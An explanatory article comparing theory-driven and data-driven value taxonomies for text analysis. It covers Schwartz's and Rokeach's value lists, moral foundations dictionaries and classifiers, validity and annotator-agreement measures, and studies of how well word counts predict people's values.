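# Finding Values in Text: Theory-Driven and Data-Driven Taxonomies Compared

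## What a value taxonomy is and the two ways to build one

A value taxonomy is a set of named categories for the things people treat as important, often arranged in several levels, with rules for what belongs in each. Researchers use one to count and compare how often writers express each value in a large body of text, such as essays, forum posts or transcripts, and which values appear together. In top-down (theory-driven) work, researchers fix the categories before reading any of the texts, usually by taking a list from psychology. In bottom-up (data-driven) work, they form the categories from the texts themselves, or from words or ratings they collected for the purpose.

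An invented passage shows the difference:

> The Lisbon offer is the job I've wanted for ten years, and the money would finally clear our debts. But Mum can't manage the stairs any more, and she sat up with me through every fever I ever had. My brother says it's my life and I should go. I think I'd be ashamed.

One coder uses the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The long-wanted job goes under achievement, meaning personal success by social standards. Worry about the mother goes under benevolence, the welfare of people close to oneself, and the brother's advice goes under self-direction, or independent thought and action. The rest is harder to classify. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz's chapter for the European Social Survey, lists the items that mark each value. Wealth is listed as a marker of power, but a person clearing debts is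 surely after security. The fevers could go under any of three values, because returning favours marks security, honouring parents marks conformity, and the sentence as a whole sounds like benevolence.

A second coder, with no list, writes "dream job", "freedom from debt", "care for a sick parent", "gratitude" and "shame at letting family down". This coder can record gratitude, which none of Schwartz's ten values covers. But a colleague might have written "filial duty" for the same sentence, and the method gives no way to decide whether the two labels name the same value. The free labels also don't show how the values relate to each other. Schwartz's theory places achievement and benevolence on opposite sides of a circle, so the first coder can classify the passage as a conflict between the two and count it with similar cases.

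### What counts as a value

Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 survey shaped most later work, defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving or one end state of existence is personally or socially preferable to its opposite (reported in Steinert, 2023, *Psychology and Value*). *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". By that definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. A looser definition suits work on text: a value is something that a person or group treats, or a text presents, as important or desirable and as a guide to choices.

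Values are easy to confuse with topics, attitudes and norms. A topic is what a text is about. The Lisbon passage is about work, money and illness, but another writer could cover all three while caring about different things. An attitude is how much someone favours or disfavours a particular object. Spendrup, Eriksson and Fernqvist (2021), in *Swedish consumers´ attitudes and values to genetic modification and conventional plant breeding*, asked 1,500 Swedes about both attitudes and values. Attitudes to genetically modified crops were more negative among people who prized universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence, and more positive among those who prized power and achievement. Those values apply to much more than crops. A norm is a rule for a kind of situation, such as "grown children look after their parents". Several values can support one norm, and people can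 follow it without holding any of them.

Personality traits are also similar to values. According to Steinert, traits describe what people are like, while values are what people find important and offer as reasons. Researchers do not always maintain this distinction. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) includes 453 "value dimensions" from 44 psychological questionnaires, and some of these are facets of extraversion, such as social boldness.

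Schwartz (2022) holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one value they cherish but conflict with another. If that is right, writers will state their values when describing a dilemma, but readers will mostly have to infer them from accounts of an ordinary day.

### Rokeach's thirty-six

Rokeach's survey has 18 terminal values, which are end states such as pleasure, self-respect or a world at peace, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as being honest or polite. Respondents rank each set from most to least important. Rokeach had no theory from which to derive the list. According to Schwartz, Rokeach took values from the literature, interviews with people in Michigan and words for personality traits, then cut them down to a set with minimal correlation and overlap in meaning.

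Hollen (1967), in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a master's thesis that Rokeach supervised, records the rules behind an earlier version with twelve values of each kind. Rokeach's group dropped synonyms, highly correlated values, values that nearly everyone ranked very high or very low, and values that did not separate known subgroups of college students. A value that everyone ranks first can't be used to tell students apart, but it may appear often in their writing, so these rules suit a test of individual differences better than a catalogue of what people care about. Schwartz notes that the final list also leaves out tradition and power.

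Hollen also describes an early bottom-up study from 1949, in which M. B. Smith asked people an open question about what they thought important in life and sorted the answers into categories. Economic security came first, followed by home and family life, then liberty and freedom, with getting ahead on the job further down the list. These categories are more concrete than Rokeach's or Schwartz's, and they fit the Lisbon passage easily.

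### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz started from three requirements he thought every society faces: individuals' biological needs, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. For instance, he derived conformity from the last two, because groups hold together only if members restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, along with the narrower values from the 2012 revision.

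| Value | Central goal | Higher-order group | In the 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | One value |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement | One value |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | One value |
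| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face (public image, bordering security) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break expectations | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility (bordering self-transcendence) |
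| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motivation. Power and achievement, for example, both involve a concern with social superiority. Values across the circle from each other conflict. For example, accepting inherited customs (tradition) tends to get in the way of seeking novelty (stimulation). The four higher-order groups form two opposed pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

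To test this, Schwartz collected ratings of 56 specific values from 25,863 people, mostly teachers and students, in 97 samples from 44 countries. For each sample, a program plotted the specific values as points on a map, placing them close together when their ratings were correlated. Analysts then looked for ten regions in the expected order. The two large oppositions appeared in 96 and 94 of the 97 samples. The borders between the ten values were much less consistent. All ten had their own region in only 29% of samples, though in 84% each had either its own region or one shared with a neighbour. When the ten are used as labels for text, mix-ups between neighbours are therefore to be expected, and mix-ups between opposites are more worrying. The fit was also somewhat better in Western samples than in those from the Far East and South America, and everyone tested came from a literate society.

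Schwartz's theory was based partly on data from the start. He used factors that earlier researchers had found in ratings, and de Wet and colleagues (2022) point out that he drew heavily on Rokeach's lists at first. He then changed the theory in response to results. He redrew the circle because tradition appeared further from the centre than conformity, and he dropped spirituality as a possible eleventh value because a distinct region for it appeared in only 42% of samples.

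The revision to nineteen values was made the same way. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) began with Schwartz's remark from twenty years earlier that his "partitioning of the space is arbitrary", because the circle is a continuum, like the colour wheel. They looked for sensible places to divide it more finely, using both the definitions of the values and 344 existing maps from 83 countries. Humility was added because some items meant to measure tradition kept separating from the rest in the data, although the definition of tradition does not mention humility. Responses to a new questionnaire from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the separation of all nineteen values and largely supported their order around the circle.

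Kim and Kim (2025), in *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management*, grouped Korean and American students by their value ratings and concluded that the results challenge the supposed incompatibility of tradition and openness. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Schwartz claims only that a single act cannot serve two competing values. He allows that people pursue both through different acts at different times. The study is still a useful warning to coders that finding one value in a text is no evidence that its opposite is missing.

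### The moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, is narrower. It covers only moral judgement, which it treats as quick and intuitive, with reasoning coming afterwards. The central idea, as summarised in *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues, 2019), is that people inherit a small number of templates for judging acts right or wrong. The original five are care (protecting the vulnerable from harm), fairness (exchange without cheating), loyalty to one's own group, authority (respect for rank) and purity (which draws on disgust). This list too began with evidence, which Haidt and Craig Joseph took from other scholars. They assembled the first version in 2004 by comparing existing accounts of morality and social life from anthropology, psychology and the study of primates,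 and looking for recurring concerns.

The moral foundations cover what the Lisbon passage says about the mother (care, perhaps loyalty) but not what it says about the job. That gap would be a serious fault in a list meant to cover everything a writer values, though it isn't one in a theory of morality.

### The tools

Dictionary counting is the simplest way to apply a fixed list. A dictionary assigns words to categories, and a program counts how many words from each category occur in a text. Many entries are stems. In the dictionary built on the moral foundations, for example, "justifi*" matches both "justification" and "justifier". The method takes little computation and always gives the same result for the same text, but it depends on the writer using the listed words. A program looking for "care" and "loyal" would find neither in the Lisbon passage.

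To train a classifier, people label a large number of texts with the chosen categories, and a program adjusts itself until it can reproduce their labels. It can then label new texts. The classifier can recognize phrasing that no dictionary lists, but it also learns the labellers' habits and cannot return a category they never used.

A topic model needs no labels. It finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and the researcher then names each group. The groups are often subjects rather than values. For example, "offer, salary, boss" is a topic, and someone still has to argue for what the writers care about.

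A researcher can group words or texts by meaning by clustering their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, computed so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clustering then groups the items with similar numbers. "Gratitude" and "thankfulness" will end up in one cluster, but so may "loyalty" and "betrayal", because people use them in similar contexts. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, either directly or through another setting.

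Factor analysis starts from a table with people or texts in the rows and ratings or word counts in the columns, and groups the columns that rise and fall together. If people who write about church also write about their mothers, the two topics can end up in the same factor even though their meanings differ. A topic that every writer mentions equally often doesn't vary, so it won't appear in any factor. This is essentially the same problem Rokeach had with universally popular values.

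The newest method is to ask a large language model, in plain language, which values a passage expresses. The researcher can supply a list of values or leave the answer open, so the method works for both theory-driven and data-driven approaches. Ren and colleagues tested it with models from 2023 and early 2024, which are now long out of date. Given enough context and well-designed prompts, the answers matched established conclusions of value theories more than 80% of the time. Even an open prompt involves some theory, because the model learned from text that includes a great deal of psychology, and the wording of the prompt influences the answer.

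### How to tell whether a taxonomy is any good

Coverage is how much of a text's value content a taxonomy can classify. Schwartz tested something close to it by inviting local researchers to add values they thought were missing. In the 19 samples where they did so, nearly every addition fell into the region of an existing value. The one exception was a group of four citizenship values, which formed their own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. Schwartz calls such findings suggestive, not proof. They also concern words on a questionnaire, and running text may contain values that nobody thought to add.

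A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. Gibbins and Walker, in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey*, asked 71 people what they had in mind when they ranked Rokeach's terminal values. For all but one of the 18 values, the interpretations fell into more than one group, so people can mean different things by the same word even when the list is fixed.

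Convergent validity is the extent to which two measures of the same thing agree. Schwartz compared his rating survey with a second questionnaire, in which people say how much they resemble someone described in a sentence or two. Among Israeli students, the correlations between the two measures of each value included 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power and 0.44 for conformity. Agreement between a questionnaire and a text can be far lower. Matsuo and colleagues had 386 Japanese participants describe situations that followed or violated each moral foundation, and compared their use of dictionary words with their questionnaire scores. The correlations were 0.12 for care, 0.11 for fairness and close to zero for the other three.

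A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something outside itself, such as behaviour or opinion. Testing for this can show whether a finer distinction is worth making. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not. A taxonomy that combined the two into a single security category would have hidden this difference.

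Annotator agreement is how often independent readers give a text the same label. Raw percentages flatter it, because two people guessing will sometimes coincide, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers judge whether each of 100 passages expresses benevolence. Both say yes to 20, both say no to 60, and they disagree on the other 20, with each reader saying yes to ten of those. They agree on 80% of the passages, so $p_o$ = 0.80. Each reader said yes to 30 passages in total, so $p_e$ = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

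Kappa is lower for rare values. For example, two readers might check 100 passages for humility. If both find it in one passage, neither finds it in 93, and each alone finds it in three others, they agree on 94% of the passages, but kappa is only about 0.22. A high kappa doesn't establish validity either, since two readers with the same training can make the same mistake.

### The trade-off

A fixed list is meant to define each value in advance and make results comparable across studies. If one team finds more benevolence in sermons and another finds less in company reports, readers should be able to compare the two results. A list built from the texts is meant to cover the values in them and fit them well. It can include gratitude if gratitude appears in the texts, and researchers don't have to classify clearing a debt as power.

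Both promises can fail. Two teams' findings about "benevolence" are comparable only if both teams picked Schwartz's list from the dozens available and their coders would put the mother's night watches in the same category. A list formed from one collection of texts may fit only that collection, and its categories also depend on the number of clusters somebody chose, the wording of a prompt, or the names a researcher later gave the groups.

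## Moral foundations word lists

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, tested the prediction that liberals would rely mostly on care and fairness, and conservatives about equally on all five moral foundations. For one of their four studies, which compared sermons by liberal and conservative pastors, they built the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) to measure moral language. Later researchers adopted it as the default tool for finding the foundations in text.

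The dictionary's developers drew its words from the theory, with some help from thesauruses and colleagues. As Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) describe in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, the developers listed typical words for each category, added synonyms, related terms and antonyms, and then removed words that didn't fit. Each foundation has a virtue category for upholding it and a vice category for violating it. The virtue words for fairness include "justice" and "fair", and the vice words include "injustice" and "segregate". An extra category holds general moral words such as "wrong" and "good". The dictionary has 295 words and stems, or about 32 per category.

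In 2019 a group that included Haidt and Graham released a second version, MFD 2.0. They again started from expert lists, but then used embeddings to find words with similar meanings. Kennedy and colleagues count 204 words per category, while *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) gives about 210. The makers tested the dictionary on essays of about 100 words that people from 58 countries wrote in answer to set questions. According to Provalis Research, which offers the dictionary for its text-analysis software, MFD 2.0 had higher average validity than the first version. However, essays written to order are probably an easier test than ordinary writing.

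The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, kept the five foundations but took the choice of words away from the experts. Online workers each received a news article and one foundation, and highlighted every passage where they saw that foundation. The weight of a word is the share of its appearances that fell inside a highlight:

$$\text{weight}(w, f) = \frac{\text{times readers highlighted } w \text{ for foundation } f}{\text{times they saw } w \text{ while looking for } f}$$

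If readers looking for care saw "hospital" 200 times and highlighted it 50 times (invented numbers), its weight for care would be 0.25. The word also gets a weight for each of the other four foundations. The resulting list has 3,270 words, according to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*.

The three dictionaries have quite different vocabularies, even though they are supposed to measure the same five moral foundations. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found only 281 words common to MFD and MFD 2.0, which is just under half of the older list and 14% of the newer one. Almost nine in ten eMFD words are in neither. Some of that difference is intended, since the eMFD gives weight to any word that often appears in moral passages, including words with no moral meaning of their own. But its weights also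 reflect the subjects of the thousand or so news articles it was built from, most of them about politics.

### Scoring a sentence

Here is an invented sentence, scored with MFD 2.0:

> My father showed no compassion when I sold my share of the shop.

The program first splits the sentence into its 13 words and looks up each one. Three are in the dictionary: "father" counts towards authority, and "compassion" and "share" count towards care. It then divides the hits for each foundation by the length of the text:

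$$\text{score}_f = 100 \times \frac{n_f}{N}$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of hits for foundation $f$ and $N$ is the number of words. The sentence scores 15.4 for care (2 of 13) and 7.7 for authority (1 of 13).

A human reader would probably agree that the sentence is about care, but for only one of the two reasons. "Share" is a false hit because here it means part of a business. "Father" is also a false hit, since the writer says nothing about obedience or rank. The program assigns "compassion" to the right foundation but wrongly files it under the virtue, when the writer is complaining that the father had none.

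The word lists can miss expressions of care. In the Lisbon passage, the mother "sat up with me through every fever I ever had", but those words score zero for care.

The same errors occur in real texts. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 140-word Reddit post that registered as authority because it contained the word "refuse" once. They also compared posts that mention fathers with posts that mention mothers. With MFD 2.0, the father posts scored higher on authority and the mother posts higher on care, a difference that reflects the choices of the people who assigned the words more than it reflects the families. MFD 2.0 also omits some inflected forms. For example, it includes "deify" but not "deified".

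Dividing the number of hits by text length is important, especially for eMFD. Before that step, the correlation between length and hits was 0.59 for MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for eMFD, so a raw eMFD count measures little more than the length of the text.

Older texts also produce false hits. Ramezani and colleagues traced the meanings of moral words through two centuries of books and found that many began with concrete meanings. In the 1800s, "discrimination" commonly meant telling things apart, such as kinds of fruit. Anyone who runs a modern dictionary over Victorian prose will wrongly count such uses as concern about unjust treatment.

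### Do liberals and conservatives use different moral words?

In the original 2009 study, the sermons differed in the predicted direction for every foundation except loyalty. In *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages*, Frimer (2019), who had led the work on MFD 2.0, ran two large replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organizations. On average, only 30% of the predicted differences replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original study.

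Frimer then pooled 303,680 texts or speakers in a meta-analysis. Conservatives used more purity words (a correlation of 0.14 with conservatism) and slightly more authority words (0.05). They used fewer loyalty words (−0.08), the opposite of the prediction. The use of care and fairness words did not differ reliably. Even the purity result is weak, since a correlation of 0.14 means ideology accounts for about 2% of the variation.

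Someone who still believes the theory has two possible explanations. The first is that politicians who want votes from everybody have reason to use everybody's moral vocabulary, whatever they privately think. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, cite work on American campaigns in which candidates' moral language matched their own voters' preferences and the parties' differences faded after the primaries. Their own counts give this explanation little support. They applied MFD 2.0 to 349 American and British speeches, some written for the whole nation and some for party supporters. Left and right used each foundation to a similar degree in both settings, and mostly used the same words.

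The other explanation is that the parties use the same words with different meanings. To test it, Kraft and Klemmensen took every sentence that contained a dictionary word, removed that word, and computed an embedding of the rest. If the parties mean different things by "fair", sentences around fairness words should resemble each other more within a party than between parties. In Britain this pattern was clearest for fairness. In the United States only loyalty stood out, and the evidence was weak, short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

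The method may be measuring differences in topic rather than meaning. In Kraft and Klemmensen's main example, from the 2016 presidential debates, Hillary Clinton wanted the wealthy to pay their "fair share" of tax, and Donald Trump wanted NATO members to pay their "fair share" of defence costs. The surrounding words have little in common, so the method treats the two statements as far apart. But both speakers seem to mean that someone should pay what they owe, and the difference in who owes it is one of topic. (The dictionary also lists "share" under care, so that word doesn't make either statement count as fairness.) Kraft and Klemmensen used debates because both sides have to answer the same questions, and there the contexts of loyalty and authority words did not differ significantly between the parties.

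The choice of dictionary may also matter. The eMFD's developers did find some of the expected pattern in news articles, where Breitbart, a far-right site, emphasized loyalty and authority. But the null results above came from speeches, so the contrast can't be attributed to the dictionary alone. Nguyen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by scoring the same texts with word counts and with a trained classifier. The two methods led to different conclusions about how moral concerns relate to people's stances, and the researchers suggest that many earlier findings need to be re-examined.

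### Predicting people's moral concerns from their posts

Studies of this kind usually assume that people who use purity words care about purity. Kennedy and colleagues were the first to check this assumption against questionnaires on a large scale. Visitors to the research website yourmorals.org filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has six items for each foundation, and gave access to their Facebook posts. After removing very short posts, posts in other languages and people with fewer than ten posts, the team had 107,798 status updates from 2,691 people, an average of 1,158 words per person.

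They turned each person's posts into numbers in nine ways and used each set to predict that person's questionnaire scores. They measured success by cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores that a model explains among people it wasn't fitted to. The team fitted each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeated this until each fifth had been the test set once, and ran the whole procedure ten times. An R² of zero means the model predicts no better than guessing the average for everyone, and a useless model can score slightly below zero.

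| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD, word count | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| MFD 2.0, word count | 2.7% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| MFD, similarity | 4.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| MFD 2.0, similarity | 3.0% | −0.3% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| LIWC, word count | 4.0% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| LIWC, similarity | 5.7% | 2.4% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
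| Topic model (300 topics) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| GloVe embeddings | 7.2% | 2.9% | 10.9% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| BERT embeddings | 8.8% | 3.2% | 11.7% | 18.8% | 20.9% |

For the "similarity" rows, the program compares embeddings instead of counting words. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a dictionary category, does the same for a person's posts, and measures how close the two averages are. A post about nursing a sick child can then score for care without containing any listed word. LIWC is a general-purpose dictionary with 73 categories, including pronouns, emotions and family. GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding, while BERT, a neural language model from 2018, adjusts the embedding to the surrounding words.

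Some library catalogues carry an abstract of *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* that gives a range from 0.04 for fairness to 0.21 for purity, but the best fairness result in the published table is 3.2%.

The original dictionary does very badly. Its 1.0% for care corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, close to the 0.12 that Matsuo and colleagues found with their Japanese version. Better vocabulary helps a good deal. Purity rises from 2.2% to 10.0% between the two word counts, and authority rises from 1.6% to 7.2% when the old list is used with similarity instead of counting. So missing words, rather than the five categories, account for some of the failure.

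The open-vocabulary methods, which use all the words people wrote, do better still. The main difference between the stronger and weaker methods is whether they analyze all of a person's language or only the moral words, rather than whether they work bottom-up. LIWC is also a fixed list, and it nearly matches the topic model. The stronger methods also use far more features, and researchers can't tell from BERT's 768 what a value looks like in writing.

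In a second analysis, Kennedy and colleagues examined which words were associated with each moral concern. People with higher scores for purity, care and fairness used more words from the matching virtue categories of MFD 2.0. There was no such link for loyalty or authority. People high in loyalty wrote more about team sports and honouring members of the military, and people high in authority wrote more about family, socializing and daily life.

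Fairness was hard to predict with every method, so the word lists can't be the only reason. The questionnaire is partly responsible. Its internal consistency, or how closely the items for one foundation agree, was 0.64 for fairness and 0.87 for purity, and no method can predict the noise in a score. The five foundations rank in the same order by consistency as by BERT's R², but the gap in consistency is much too small to account for a sixfold gap in R². Kennedy and colleagues point out that care and fairness scores also varied less between people, which is the same problem that arises with a value almost everyone endorses.

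Purity has the opposite problem. The results show that purity scores are traceable in language, but that language may reflect religion rather than purity itself. People high in purity were marked by posts containing prayers, biblical quotations and thanks to God, and by less swearing and less talk of sex. A model that simply detected religious people would do well on this test.

A reasonable defence of counting fairness words in newspapers is that word lists measure what a text expresses, and a text may express fairness however its writer answers a questionnaire. This defence doesn't justify drawing conclusions about people from the words in their posts.

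### How much of everyday talk is moral

In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) examined how much ordinary language the foundations apply to. They first asked participants to guess what share of their conversations touched on morality. The average guess, across several versions of the question, was 21.5%. They then looked at what people said and wrote.

The speech data came from 542 Americans who carried a phone app that recorded short snippets of sound at intervals through the day. Trained assistants read all 50,961 transcripts and labelled 3.9% with at least one foundation. Another 0.8% contained only "thin" morality, general words such as "right" or "wrong" with no particular foundation behind them. About one in six of the moral snippets, which made up 4.7% of the total, therefore fit none of the five foundations. This is a rare direct measure of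 how much of the moral domain the foundations cover.

To study writing, the team returned to the pool of Facebook users that Kennedy and colleagues had sampled from. Assistants labelled about 7,000 posts, half chosen at random and half for their similarity to the words in the original MFD. The team trained a BERT classifier on a large set of labelled tweets, then on these posts, and applied it to all 111,886 posts. The classifier marked 2.2% as moral. Fairness made up 47.5% of the moral content and care 31.4%.

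The concern people wrote about most often was also the one Kennedy and colleagues could predict least well. These findings are compatible because a common value doesn't necessarily distinguish one writer from another.

The 2.2% is a rough estimate. Readers agreed only moderately on whether a post was moral, scoring 0.59 on a version of kappa that tends to give higher scores when labels are rare. Some of their labels were also debatable. They counted "Ew. That looks disgusting" as a violation of purity and "I love you too sweet pea" as care. A stricter reading would lower the share. The share might be higher if the classifier missed moral posts phrased unlike those in its training set, half of which the old dictionary had helped to select. The participants were American volunteers, and people may think about right and wrong far more than they talk about it.

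Even if the true figure were three times as high, more than nine posts in ten would fall outside the moral foundations. Those posts still contain values. Participants in the same study thought they talked most about food and their careers, and people who talk about a promotion or a good dinner are often saying what matters to them. The study didn't count non-moral values, so its results don't show what fraction of all values the foundations cover. But a researcher who studies what people treat as important in daily life and looks only for the foundations will leave most of the material unlabelled.

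### From word lists to trained classifiers

Many researchers have moved from dictionaries to trained classifiers, which keep the five foundations but rely on annotators' judgments instead of a word list. These classifiers are usually trained on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains about 35,000 tweets on charged subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 American election and #MeToo. Because the corpus is divided into seven datasets on different subjects, *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) uses it to compare moral language between domains.

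A classifier trained on one kind of text may learn its subject matter instead of its morality. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues combined the tweets with sentences from news articles and with Reddit comments, 87,135 examples in all, and trained a model called Mformer to recognize each foundation. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a text with the foundation a higher score than a text without it. Mformer beat existing methods by 4 to 12% on held-out texts from the same three sources and by up to 17% on four datasets it had not trained on. Unlike the dictionaries, it also didn't tend to link fathers with authority and mothers with care.

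Studies also differ in how they decide which labels are correct when annotators disagree. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if even one annotator saw it, and by that rule 41% of the tweets expressed care. Atari and colleagues required a majority and found that only 2.2% of private posts were moral at all. Most of the gap must come from the texts, since people tweeting about a protest are more likely to moralize than people posting holiday pictures. But the rule affects every such percentage, so totals from two studies that use the same foundations can't be compared without checking the rule each one used.

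General-purpose language models can now do the labelling without special training. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska compared models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 texts. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators and overlooked fewer moral texts than people did. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers found that language models missed much of the moral content that specially trained classifiers caught. The two studies use different standards of comparison, because a trained classifier scores higher for reproducing its labellers' habits. The models in both studies are several generations old, so their scores matter less now than whose labels count as right.

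### Were these the right foundations?

The discussion so far assumes that the five categories are right. If they were wrong, even a perfect classifier would give misleading results. In 2023 a group that included Haidt and Graham, who helped develop the theory, used questionnaire data from 25 populations to revise the list, replacing fairness with two foundations. Equality is the concern that everyone should receive the same, and proportionality is the concern that people should receive what they have earned.

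None of the three dictionaries distinguishes equality from proportionality. A speech demanding equal pay for all and a speech demanding that hard work be rewarded can both score high on fairness, although the speakers want opposite things. This split may help explain why the British parties used fairness words in such different contexts. Haidt wrote in 2012 that fairness often implies equality on the left and proportionality on the right. The split might also partly explain why fairness was predicted poorly in the Facebook study, since a score that combines two different concerns is hard to predict, but nobody has rerun that study with the new questionnaire. Annotators of the Reddit comments labeled equality and proportionality separately, but Nguyen and colleagues merged the two labels because their other sources had only one.

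Other researchers have proposed liberty and honour as further foundations. Atari and colleagues accept that the five may not cover the whole moral domain, and describe the theory as an account of what people moralize, not of what is right. On that view, the list is supposed to be revised. The defence is fair, but revisions create a problem for text analysis. Existing dictionaries and labelled corpora still measure the old categories, and researchers keep using them because they are available.

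The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues pose a more basic challenge with their theory of morality as cooperation. They argue that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation, and that the list of moral values should follow from the list of problems. This gives seven values: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. Unlike Haidt and Graham's list, Curry's has separate entries for family, bravery and property, but none for purity.

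The two theories would sort the Lisbon passage differently. Moral foundations theory would put the sick mother under care, in the same category as a stranger in need. Curry's list separates the duty to family from the debt for all those nights of nursing, which is closer to what the writer seems to be weighing. But purity was the most visible of the five foundations on Facebook, so Curry's list, which leaves it out, seems to lose something that distinguishes people from one another. The loss would be smaller than it looks if the purity language really reflects religion, as the prayers and Bible verses suggest. Word counts can't decide between the theories, because either theory's categories will turn up in almost any large collection of text when the dictionary was built for them.

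## Schwartz's values as labels for texts

Schwartz's values began as questionnaire items that people rate by how important each one is in their own lives. To use the values as labels for texts, researchers also need a rule for deciding when a text expresses one.

### A dictionary for the ten values

The Personal Values Dictionary (Ponizovskiy and colleagues, 2020) relies on word counts. Its makers chose its more than 1,000 entries using theoretical criteria and earlier lists of value words, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022). An older dictionary had only three words per value, too few to find much in ordinary writing.

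Ponizovskiy's team tested the dictionary on five collections of text, including blogs, American fiction, Facebook updates and short essays about people's own values and behaviour. They checked which of the ten scores rose and fell together, and compared the pattern with Schwartz's circle. The four higher-order groups matched the theory well in all five collections, but some individual values were out of place. Universalism tended to merge with the conservation values, although benevolence should separate them. Hedonism and benevolence were often close together, although they should be far apart on the circle.

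This comparison tests construct validity because the theory predicts how each value relates to the others. A score that measures universalism should rise with benevolence and fall as power rises. If it rises with tradition and security instead, the word list may measure something else, perhaps talk about society in general.

A misplaced value could come from a poor word list or from a real difference between texts and ratings, and we can't tell which from the map alone. Schwartz's circle describes how importance ratings vary between people, while a text usually describes particular events. Someone writing about a birthday dinner will mention both pleasure and family, wherever those values sit on the circle. Fischer and colleagues cite evidence that even people's own reports follow a different pattern within single situations. Power and hedonism go together when researchers compare people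 across many situations, but not within one situation.

Comparing the scores with people's own value ratings avoids this problem. Some of the Facebook users and essay writers had filled in Schwartz's survey. The correlations between text and survey scores for the same value ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 for the essays and from 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook, and several of the ten were not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation between people, about as little as the moral foundations word counts explained for care. The correlations were probably higher for the essays because their writers had been asked about their values.

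Fischer and colleagues then tried the dictionary on stories. In two studies, 106 and 152 people wrote about episodes from their own lives, such as a positive experience and a great challenge. The average correlation between the stories' dictionary scores and the writers' questionnaire answers was 0.07 in the first study and 0.12 in the second. In a third study, 150 people made up stories about ambiguous material, and the average correlation was 0.01.

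Benevolence ranked first in both the life stories and the questionnaires. Achievement ranked higher in the stories than in the questionnaires, probably because the episodes people choose to tell often involve proving themselves. Scores from the stories therefore partly reflect the writing task as well as the writers' priorities.

### Merging four inventories

In 2022 Kiesel and colleagues proposed a larger scheme for people to apply by hand. They combined four existing lists. According to *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), these were Schwartz's nineteen values, Rokeach's survey, a list by Brown and Crace, and the World Values Survey. The combined scheme groups 54 specific values into 20 categories, according to *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For example, "be creative"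 and "be curious" both belong to the category "self-direction: thought".

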